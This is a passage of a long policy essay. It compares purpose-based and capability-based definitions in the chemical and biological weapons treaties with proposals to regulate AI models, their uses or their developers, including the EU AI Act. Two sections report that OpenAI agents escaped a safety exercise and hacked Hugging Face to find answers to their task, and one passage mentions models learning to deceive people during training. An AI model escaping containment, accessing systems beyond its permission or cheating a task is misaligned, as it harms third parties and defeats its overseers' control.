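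The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar test in Article II. It begins with a broad definition by capability, which leaves few loopholes. A "toxic chemical" is any chemical whose action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. That must cover many ordinary products, so the Convention adds a purpose test to avoid overreach. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't rely on poisoning anyone, and law enforcement.

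Neither treaty needs to name an agent to ban its use as a weapon. In 2011 the BWC Seventh Review Conference reaffirmed that Article I covers every new discovery and technique in the life sciences and in any other field relevant to the treaty. In August 2020, two months after the chemical treaty's new entries for Novichok agents took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. According to Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020), the toxin in his blood resembled the newly listed agents but was not itself on the list. Its use was still illegal under the treaty's general purpose criterion.

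### The Soviet violation

The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty in April 1972 and was violating it when it came into force in March 1975. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of an existing weapons programme at the end of 1971. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites.

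Many of them belonged to Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *Biopreparat* describes it as a pharmaceutical and vaccine company that served as cover for weapons work. About half of its staff developed weapons and the other half worked on cures and antidotes, so the cover story was partly true. The government also had a real interest in civilian biotechnology. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a top-secret 1971 decree that set up the military work and a 1974 decree that promoted the same science in medicine, farming and industry.

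A visitor to one of these institutes would have seen the freezers and fermenters that any vaccine maker needs. The treaty bans equipment designed to use germs as weapons, but *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a Red Cross (ICRC) overview, notes that few items can be identified by their design as having no other use. The test of types and quantities also had a gap, because the treaty limits the germs a country may hold but doesn't mention the capacity to grow them. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight factories that the Soviet Union kept ready to produce thousands of tonnes of agents within a year if war seemed likely. While those factories were idle, an inspector would have had little to count.

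The Biological Weapons Convention gave inspectors no right to visit laboratories. Britain's original draft included on-site inspection and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. Without the research ban, a laboratory could study dangerous germs for any reason and broke the treaty only once the study became "development" of a weapon.

A country that had ended its weapons programme couldn't easily prove it either. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969 and let journalists watch it destroy the weapons. The Soviet health minister visited the former American laboratories in 1972, as their conversion to cancer research was beginning, and complained that the visit was superficial. According to Zilinskas, the KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans had a secret programme. American intelligence had helped spread this idea by feeding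 the Soviets false reports through a double agent until 1971, though Leitenberg doubts the reports affected Soviet decisions.

Lack of access was a bigger problem than the treaty's wording. The Soviet programme was illegal on any reasonable reading, and a government willing to hide it would also have hidden work on germs that the treaty banned by name. The West learned much of what it knew from a defector in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. American and European conversion projects later brought outsiders into the Biopreparat sites, where they could confirm that the work had become civilian. Russia never opened its three main military laboratories, and Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that there was no way of knowing whether weapons work continued there.

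### What inspection adds

The chemical treaty has almost the same definition as the biological one, but it also has schedules, declarations and inspectors. The inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look. OPCW (2021) reported that inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 98% of declared chemical weapons by December 2021. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023. Nobody can give a comparable figure for biological weapons, because the biological treaty has no inspectors.

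Since the definitions are similar, they can't explain much of the difference in results. Inspection probably explains much of it, but the chemical treaty had other advantages. It came into force after the Cold War, when the largest owners of chemical weapons were ready to give them up. Chemical arsenals also weigh thousands of tonnes, whereas a country that destroys its stock of a germ can grow more from a single vial.

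Syria shows how much inspection depends on what a government declares. It joined the chemical treaty in 2013, and by the following year inspectors had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. But *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that President Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons. Only a new government, after Assad fell in December 2024, helped inspectors look for what he had hidden. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs in August 2026.

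A second case involving Navalny allows a more direct comparison, because both treaties cover the poison. He died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (2026) that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, and that poisoning was highly likely the cause of death. Russia said he died naturally.

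The governments accused Russia of breaking both treaties but complained only to the OPCW. Legal scholar Barry de Vries explains in the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) that they did so because the chemical treaty lets the OPCW investigate, while a complaint under the biological treaty goes to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia's representative argued that toxins belong only under the biological treaty, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*.

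The accusers also had to show purpose, and they did so with circumstantial evidence. Epibatidine doesn't occur naturally in Russia, and the Czech Republic (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that no "plausible benign explanation" existed for its presence. However, a 2014 paper by the director of a Russian state institute had given a benign reason for testing the toxin, presenting the work as painkiller research, according to The Insider's *The study had nothing to do with treatment*. The news site argues that the paper was really about how to detect the substance.

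Inspectors might not settle the matter. Any member of the chemical treaty can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but Meduza notes that none has. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that an ordinary laboratory had probably made the toxin and could easily remove the traces before inspectors arrived. Inspection works much better for tonnes of nerve agent in a warehouse than for an amount that would fit in a test tube.

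### Incapacitating chemicals and law enforcement

The scope of a purpose-based ban can still change, because people may change their minds about which purposes it permits. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", so police can use tear gas, whose effects soon wear off. But the word "including" suggests that law enforcement covers more than riot control, and the treaty doesn't define what else it covers.

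On 26 October 2002, Russian special forces used a secret chemical, believed to be based on the anaesthetic fentanyl, against armed Chechen separatists who were holding about 900 hostages in a Moscow theatre. The chemical killed more than 120 of the hostages, according to *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons* (Crowley and Dando, 2024). Using the same chemical in a war would have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia could call this a police operation, and in 2018 it told other members that the treaty didn't regulate such use.

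In December 2021, the members decided by 85 votes to 10 that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision, OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), relies on a finding by the organisation's scientific advisers that such chemicals can have a very low safety margin as aerosols, because the dose spreads unevenly, people react differently and the police need the chemicals to work fast. Supporters also wanted to stop countries from hiding military research. The US State Department, quoted in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* (2021), said that governments could no longer pursue an offensive capability "under the guise" of law enforcement.

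According to a presentation by Dando (2020), Russia had wanted the members to define the disputed terms and then amend the treaty. Two days before the members adopted the decision, Russia joined China, Iran and Syria in rejecting it, arguing that it exceeded the members' powers and could have no legal effect. Crowley and Dando share the majority's view that the decision only clarified existing law. But by 2021 most members considered a use illegal that had been open to argument in 2002, even though the treaty's wording had not changed.

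The members had to name a group of chemicals and a method of delivery to settle what the purpose meant, and this created the loopholes that lists usually have. Crowley and Dando point out that the decision doesn't define "central nervous system-acting chemicals" or cover chemicals that affect other parts of the body. It doesn't mention dart guns and might not apply to general-purpose equipment such as an air blower. It is also explicitly based on the current state of science, which the advisers must keep under review, so governments could reopen the argument if chemists developed a safer agent.

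### Purpose as an exemption

Rules that define dangerous research by capability sometimes use purpose to decide what to leave out. The US health department did this in HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), which required special review of pathogens that scientists had made more likely to cause a pandemic. A pathogen didn't count as "enhanced" if scientists had modified it in the course of either of two kinds of work:

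- surveillance, including collecting samples and sequencing them
- activities "associated with developing and producing vaccines", such as making strains that grow well

These exclusions had a good reason. Flu vaccine manufacturers need fast-growing viruses, and they need new ones regularly because flu keeps changing. Having a federal panel review each new strain could delay the vaccine without making anyone safer.

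But many riskier projects also relate to vaccines or surveillance. The Congressional Research Service (2022) reports that scientists defend gain-of-function research as a way to develop better medical countermeasures and surveillance, which is very close to what the framework excluded. An applicant could honestly describe a project that way, and an official could not easily show that the description was wrong. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found no broad agreement on how far this kind of research has led directly to vaccines, although it has taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread.

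Suppose a federally funded laboratory wants to make an unlisted animal flu virus grow faster, and its scientists expect the new virus to spread easily between people and make them seriously ill. They could truthfully describe the project as a step towards a vaccine or as basic research on how flu adapts. This table shows how much the description matters under four rules.

| Rule | Described as vaccine development | Described as basic virology |
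|---|---|---|
| US select agent list | No registration, because the virus isn't listed | The same |
| 2017 framework | Arguably excluded, so no departmental review | Departmental review before funding |
| 2026 US policy | Covered, but officials should weigh the benefit of a vaccine | Covered, with less benefit to weigh |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Allowed as peaceful | The same |

The description matters most under the 2017 framework. If the funding agency accepted the vaccine description, the project would not be reviewed against any of the framework's eight funding criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question. An agency that wanted to fund the work had little reason to challenge that description.

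The weapons treaty is harder to manipulate in this way because it separates peaceful purposes from hostile ones, so someone building a weapon has to lie to evade it. The 2017 exclusion distinguished between peaceful purposes, and a single experiment can easily have more than one. It also exempted research because of its purpose, which makes no difference in an accident, since an escaped flu virus would be just as infectious however the laboratory had described its work.

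### What purpose could mean for an AI model

Campaigners against superintelligence mostly fear that well-meaning developers will accidentally lose control of what they have built. A law based on purpose would do little to prevent that, which is why ControlAI's draft bill does not allow good intentions as a defence. Such a law is more useful against deliberate misuse, where the aims of the developer and the customer affect the danger.

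A general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same model might draft a school's newsletter and help a fraudster, and its developer may know about neither use. A regulator who wanted to judge the model as well as its users would need evidence of what the developer built it to do.

Training data is the closest equivalent to types and quantities. A company that says its model reads chest scans should be able to explain why it trained the model on thousands of examples of network break-ins. Comparing training data with the stated purpose could work well for specialised AI, because a narrow purpose justifies only a narrow range of data, but it works badly for a general assistant, because a company that wants its model to help with everything can justify almost any data in almost any quantity.

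The later stages of training reveal more. The examples a developer chooses for fine-tuning and the results it rewards show which skills it wanted to improve, but not why. A company that tests its clients' security and a criminal gang might both reward a model for breaking into networks.

Marketing is much easier to inspect, and American regulators already use a manufacturer's advertising as evidence of whether a product is a medical device. A test based on marketing would catch a company that openly sold its model as a tool for stalking people. A more careful company would avoid this by changing its advertising, much as an applicant under the 2017 framework could describe its research as vaccine work.

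Access terms are better evidence if the company enforces them. Almost any company can ban making weapons in terms that few customers read. It costs more to verify who the customers are, offer the most sensitive biological functions only to recognised laboratories, and turn away people who can't explain what they want. A regulator could inspect the company's records to see whom it refused and whether it closed the accounts of customers who broke the terms. Suppliers of synthetic DNA already check their customers in similar ways.

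This evidence is available only while the company controls access to the model. If the company publishes the model's weights, it no longer has customers to question or accounts to close, and anyone can download the weights and fine-tune the model for a purpose the company never intended.

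## The case for regulating uses or developers instead of models

Some critics think lawmakers should stop trying to sort AI models into kinds. One group would regulate what people do with AI, so that software for screening job applicants would face the same rules whether its developer started from a general-purpose model or built it for that one task. Another group would regulate the companies that spend the most on developing AI, and hold them responsible for how they train, test and secure everything they build.

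A law that regulates uses defines its scope by purpose, but it applies to each use separately, so nobody has to decide what a general-purpose model as a whole is for.

### Why a general-purpose model makes a poor target

Wang and colleagues make the fullest argument for regulating uses, and they begin with narrow AI. Programs that score loans, screen tenants and rank job applicants all inform decisions about people and raise similar worries about discrimination, privacy and the right to an explanation. A legislature can therefore write one set of rules for all of them.

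A general-purpose model poses different risks in different uses. It might include unsuitable material in a children's story, invent a legal precedent or expose a client's secrets when drafting a contract, or leave a security hole in software. A single rule for the model across all these uses would have to leave out the details that make each one risky.

The different uses of a model have only its technical properties in common, such as its size and the compute used to train it. These properties are easy to measure but are often poor guides to harm. Rules based on them are therefore, as Wang and colleagues put it, "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

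SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable "critical harm". Wang and colleagues argue that such testing doesn't solve the problem, because the harm depends partly on how customers adapt the model and what they connect it to, which the developer can't foresee.

This argument works well for everyday harms but less well for catastrophes. If a model can substantially help an untrained person make a weapon, that ability is a worry whether the company sells the model as a tutor or as a laboratory assistant. Preventing such help gives lawmakers a single objective that applies across the model's uses, contrary to the argument's assumption that they lack one.

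### What Wang and colleagues recommend

The main recommendation is that regulators should normally write rules about applications and consequences. For example, a bank can't avoid a ban on discriminating against borrowers by switching to a different kind of software, so the rule doesn't go out of date when the technology changes.

They would allow rules about technical properties only as a last resort, when three conditions hold:

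- rules about uses are demonstrably impractical
- the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself
- the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms

Both catastrophic risks and some smaller ones can meet these conditions. For example, a law could require image generators to have filters against fake intimate pictures of real people, since anyone can produce them cheaply and they are hard to remove once they spread. Wang and colleagues also mention facial recognition, which some state and local governments have banned public bodies from using. Facial recognition is a narrow technology, so these bans are an awkward precedent for campaigners who assume that lawmakers can safely leave specialised AI alone.

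Their last recommendation is to look beyond AI, at the whole sequence of steps that leads to a harm. For biological weapons, existing laws rely on knowledge, materials and equipment all being hard to get, and regulators should ask which of these barriers AI weakens. If a model mostly supplies knowledge, cutting sensitive methods from published papers will stop working, but controls on materials may still work. The government could then strengthen those controls without deciding which models are general.

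### "Normal technology" and the objections to a ban

People who prefer regulating uses often believe that AI will change society gradually. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything because people and organisations adapt slowly. If they are right, regulators will have time to write rules for each use as it spreads.

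Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model safe by changing only the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether a shop or a fraudster will send it. Spam filters and banks' fraud checks are better placed to stop the fraud, and they also work against scam emails that people write themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour making society more resilient over trying to stop powerful models from spreading.

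Slow adoption is less reassuring if a system can do damage before anyone adopts it. Axios reported that in 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assigned task.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects to a ban on other grounds. In a statement issued the day the Sanders-Casar bill was announced, ITIF president Daniel Castro called the bill "a profound mistake" because AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks "remain speculative" (ITIF, 2026). He also argued that China would keep developing advanced AI, so the United States would lose its lead without removing the danger. He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development.

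Castro assumes that medical breakthroughs depend on continued progress in advanced AI generally, much as campaigners assume that specialised systems could supply them. He doesn't propose regulating uses, and only his point about China supports doing so. A Chinese company that sold hiring software in Ohio would have to obey American employment law, but an American ban on training would not bind it in China. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, similarly thinks that countries can regulate how people apply AI at home but that development at the global frontier is much harder to control, partly because governments can't easily verify what others are doing.

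### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would write the distinction between developing AI and using it into federal law. One supporter, Representative Erin Houchin, complained of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

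For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models," according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States could still regulate how people use or deploy AI, and apply general laws such as negligence law. The federal government would oversee development by regulating the largest developers. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire a licensed auditor to check it. It would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

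The draft defines "development" as what a developer does with a model before deployment. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) quotes the definition, which includes choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and testing whether it is safe to deploy. A hospital that fine-tuned a general-purpose model to read scans would presumably be developing AI during the fine-tuning and using AI once it deployed the model. A state could regulate how the hospital's doctors relied on the results, but could not pass a law specifically about how the hospital trained the model.

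Many laws affect both the development and the use of AI. Idaho's chatbot safety law, for example, applies to companies that operate chatbots, but Bullock points out that a company might have to change how it trains the model to comply. He expects courts to consider such a law's effects as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate. By the same reasoning, a court might strike down a law on chatbot use because it worked as a command to developers.

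The wording could also have overridden laws that few people want to lose. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against developing AI with the intention of producing illegal deepfakes. Texas could then still have punished people who made the deepfakes, but it could not have used that law against a company that built a tool for making them. He considered the federal part of the draft the best framework anyone had proposed, but thought the draft would do more harm than good unless its effect on the states were narrowed. House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

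The sponsors changed their approach within two months. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would impose duties that vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Unlike the draft, it does not rely on the word "development" to limit the states. According to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, it would override new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but preserve state powers over consumer and child protection. This list of subjects should be easier for a court to apply than the draft's general distinction.

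The bill went to two House committees and was still pending in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Regulating the company

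Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan would organise all frontier regulation around the developer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they compare AI companies to banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because its maker's conduct doesn't usually make it more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But they supervise the bank itself, because mismanagement can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

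AI companies also change their products constantly, and some of the risks they create don't come from a particular model. For example, a law about the properties of models wouldn't cover a company that let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or one that failed to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

Supervising the company also avoids having to decide when an altered model becomes a new one, which the European Commission's researchers found difficult. The law could require the company to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or selling. Between regular reports, the company would also have to report major decisions, whether it called them new releases or updates.

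Ball and Ramakrishnan give another good reason not to make dangerous abilities the trigger for regulation. If a company came under the law only after finding such an ability in its model, it would have a reason not to look.

They are equally critical of laws about uses, which they think can burden far more people. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs and services such as banking. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. This is stronger evidence that Texas drafted its bill badly than that rules about uses can't work, since a narrower law could cover only the decision to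 hire or reject someone. Still, legislators would need to define "use" as carefully as "model".

The Carnegie paper doesn't specify the companies' duties, which could range from publishing information to constant inspection like that of nuclear power plants. Disclosure alone may not achieve much. Bullock notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's transparency law by publishing a brief, general safety framework. ARI, an American advocacy group, complains that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The Great American AI Act came closer, since its auditors would have assessed adequacy, but Bullock found it unclear what would happen to a company that failed.

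### A company that makes only specialised AI

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for their trigger would apply the law to any company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This work is covered only if its express or foreseeable aim is a model that can perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks", solve problems in several domains and show reasoning or adaptability comparable to typical human cognition.

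A company that spent $2 billion a year on protein-structure predictors would have no duties under the law, because none of that money would count. Even spending on a system as versatile as AlphaFold 3 would not count, because being good at many tasks in biology is not the same as having a person's range of abilities. A carmaker that spent billions on self-driving software would also have no duties under the law, although its cars could kill people. The Carnegie paper leaves narrow systems to other rules by design.

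The proposal therefore still needs a line between narrow and general AI, but it applies that line to a company's accounts instead of its models. Mistakes would do less harm there because the line matters only for companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI. A university laboratory would never need to determine whether its model was general. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms are developing frontier systems.

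Google makes both general-purpose and specialised AI. Its spending on general-purpose models would bring the company under the law, and the duties could then extend to its specialised biological models. A start-up with an identical biological model would have no such duties. One argument for this seemingly unfair difference comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan, who describe a company with a powerful general agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has it. Together the two could create a risk that neither creates alone, and only a regulator who supervised the whole company would be likely to notice it.

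Whether a law measures spending or revenue also matters, because a well-funded laboratory could spend billions on building superintelligence before it had anything to sell. Carnegie's spending trigger would cover that laboratory, but the $500 million revenue test in the Great American AI Act would not make it a large developer. A company might try to avoid the spending trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier.

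### Systems still in training or testing

The most serious objection to regulating uses is that a system may cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule about how customers use a product would not have applied.

A defender of rules about uses could answer that running a test is itself a use. A company that gives agents software tools and lets them act is using them, and the law could require the company to keep them away from outside networks. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on uses could cover some of what developers do privately, such as trading with their own models. But lawmakers would have to specify which tests need strict containment, since few people would want it for a spam filter, and that would probably mean defining some systems by what they can do.

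Other dangers are harder to address by regulating uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a model might learn during training to deceive people, and that its customers would be unlikely to detect this. The customers may even be the victims, and it makes little sense to hold victims responsible for preventing the fraud against them.

Wang and colleagues can accept much of this because their exception for technical rules covers loss of control over advanced AI. In practice, they disagree with supporters of model rules mainly about how broad the exception should be. Regulating only uses would be a more extreme position than theirs.

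A developer rule applies before release, but it may still come too late to prevent harm. Under the Great American AI Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, but the report would have helped investigators, not prevented the attack. The FRONTIER Act goes further. According to BillTrack50, it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would need to recognise the risk in time, so even this developer rule would sometimes depend on a judgement about a particular model.

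### Models that anyone can download

Once a company publishes a model's weights, a rule about uses has to reach thousands of users in different countries, many of them hard to identify.

The law can punish people who misuse a model, as it punishes people who plan crimes by telephone without prosecuting the telephone company. Wang and colleagues admit that deciding who else is responsible is harder than with most products. A court can usually separate a faulty brake from the rest of a car, but after someone fine-tunes a model, it may be impossible to tell which part of its behaviour came from the original developer. They still think the original developer should bear some responsibility, because the developer controls what it releases.

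Their better answer is to protect the other steps that lead to harm. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA doesn't need to know whether its customer used a model, or which one. This is a good defence against biological weapons as long as making one requires things that regulators can control. It helps less against hacking, where an attacker may need only a computer and an internet connection. Wang and colleagues also warn that AI could weaken the physical barriers by finding ways around controlled materials.

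A rule for developers has an advantage when a model's weights might be published, because the company decides whether to publish them. A regulator could require tests or safeguards before publication, but would have no control over the copies afterwards.

### Small developers

A start-up that spends $5 million on fine-tuning a published model would fall far below the Carnegie threshold. The developer rule would not cover the start-up even if it turned the model into an effective tool for breaking into networks.

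Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this problem themselves. They argue that supervising frontier companies will remain necessary, even if it isn't enough, because these companies are the first to build systems with new abilities and so will still create distinctive risks. If only a few smaller companies were making a dangerous kind of system, the government could write another developer-based rule to cover them. If dangerous models became common, they would want heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" to the question of how to regulate everyone behind the frontier.

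Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as an alternative to compute as a threshold. A user threshold would cover a small company whose product became popular, but not a company that sold a hacking tool to twenty criminals. A law against hacking would cover the second company, so rules about developers and uses work better together than either does alone.

### What evidence would change their minds

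Serious harm from an unreleased system would be the strongest evidence against relying on rules about uses. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence of this kind, but it did far less damage than the disasters campaigners fear, so Castro can still call the worst risks speculative. A test that shut down a hospital network or killed someone would be harder to dismiss. It would also give Wang and colleagues the evidence they demand that a risk is plausible and severe. Narayanan and Kapoor would have more reason to reconsider if AI repeatedly caused harm faster than institutions could respond.

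If a small company caused a catastrophe, supporters of developer rules would have to change their approach. After one such catastrophe, they might only lower the threshold. But if many small companies could cause one, a lower threshold would cover much of the software industry, and the rule would lose its main attraction. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that strict controls on using and possessing powerful models might then become necessary, though they worry about the harm to personal liberty and doubt that the controls would work without international agreement.

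Campaigners for a ban are harder to persuade with evidence. If for several years AI did harm only when customers misused it, rules about uses would look sufficient to most people. The campaigners could reply that they fear an event that happens only once, and that they would expect quiet years before it.

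## How the EU AI Act's categories have held up

The European Union's AI Act is the best available test of these definitions because it uses all three kinds in one law. It lists high-risk uses, regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose and imposes extra duties on models with certain capabilities. Few comparable laws exist. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which leaves out the United States and China, found that only the EU legally requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them.

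### Intended purpose and the 2021 proposal

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Most duties fell on the "provider", the company or person that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. Those duties depended on the system's "intended purpose", which officials would judge from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents.

Annex III of the proposal listed high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. AI in products that other safety laws already covered, such as medical devices, could also be high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage the risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

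This combination of a list and a purpose test suits narrow AI. A program sold for ranking job applicants has a clear purpose, and the list includes it. A protein-structure predictor isn't on the list, so its developer would have had few obligations. But most of the systems the proposal classed as high-risk do only one job, so it didn't treat specialised AI as safe.

General chatbots didn't fit the proposed categories. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and OpenAI intended it to help with almost anything. OpenAI could have avoided the high-risk duties by never mentioning recruitment if only the purposes a provider names had counted, even though employers used ChatGPT to rank applicants. If every foreseeable use had counted, ChatGPT would have been high-risk in several areas, and OpenAI would have had to prepare for exam marking and border control before releasing a tool that many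 people wanted for writing emails. The only duty that clearly applied was to tell people they were talking to a machine.

National governments and the European Parliament argued about this for much of the next year. The governments wanted to extend some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, while Parliament wanted separate duties for the models underneath them. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed for model developers to regulate themselves. The final Act, in force since 1 August 2024, kept the list of uses and added separate rules for models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and customers. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

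The purpose rules still apply to whatever people build on a model. A company that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants has changed the chatbot's intended purpose and takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. It's less clear whether an employer who pastes CVs into the chatbot has also changed its intended purpose.

### The definition of a general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose model in one long sentence, Article 3(63). Its main phrases are these:

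- "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". The words "including where" come before this phrase, so it describes a typical case and isn't a requirement. A developer can't escape by using another training method.
- "displays significant generality". This is close to circular, since it defines a general-purpose model as one that is general.
- "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". This is the core of the definition, and it is a test of capability. A model that does many things badly doesn't pass.
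- "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A company can't make a general model count as specialised by selling it behind a single button.
- "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". This covers a model that other companies build into their own products.
- "except AI models that are used for research, development or prototyping activities". The exception lasts until the provider places the model on the market, and it has turned out to matter a great deal.

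A lawyer could argue over the words "significant", "competently", "wide" and "distinct", and the Act gives no numbers for any of them. Its preamble gives some guidance, treating a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data.

### The speech-transcription example

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) try to make the definition of a general-purpose model usable. The Commission considered it unfeasible to list the tasks that such a model must perform, so it used an "indicative criterion" instead. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

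The 10^23 FLOP figure comes from the billion parameters in the preamble. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A billion-parameter model therefore reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission added the condition about output because producing language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason more than any other kind of output does.

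The criterion only creates an expectation. A model above the figure can fall outside the definition, and a model below it can fall inside, if its range of abilities is exceptional for its size. The Commission gives examples of both ordinary and awkward cases:

| Model | Training compute | Output that counts? | Commission's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Probably general-purpose |
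| Language model that can't do many tasks competently | 10^22 FLOP | Yes | Not general-purpose |
| Speech transcriber | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Not general-purpose if it can only transcribe |
| Music generator that follows text prompts and lyrics | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Not general-purpose if it can only make music |
| Weather model | 10^24 FLOP | No | Not general-purpose if it can only model weather or physical systems |

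Suppose a company trains the speech transcriber in the table. The model meets the indicative criterion for a general-purpose model because it outputs text and was trained with ten times the indicative amount of compute. If the company then shows that the model can only transcribe speech competently, none of the general-purpose duties apply.

The next version also translates the transcript, summarises the meeting and answers questions about what people said. Customers still think of it as transcription software, but a model that can answer any question about a recording may well be able to answer questions about other things. At some point its set of tasks is no longer "narrow", and the guidelines don't specify where that point is. They settle the easy cases quickly, which helps thousands of small developers, but the hard ones still depend on the Act's vague wording.

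AlphaFold 3 is a clearer case. The criterion excludes it, however much compute went into it, because it doesn't produce text, speech, pictures or video. To include it, the Commission would have to make an exception and find it general, as Bengio and colleagues' classification of it might suggest. Campaigners who want to protect such tools should like this result, but because the criterion depends on the form of the output, it would also exclude a model that designed dangerous toxins.

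### Systemic risk and the 10^25 presumption

A general-purpose model poses systemic risk, under the Act, if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Nobody can check that before training a model. The Act therefore presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. (How well compute predicts capability is a separate question.)

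A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will reach it, and it may learn this before the main training run starts.

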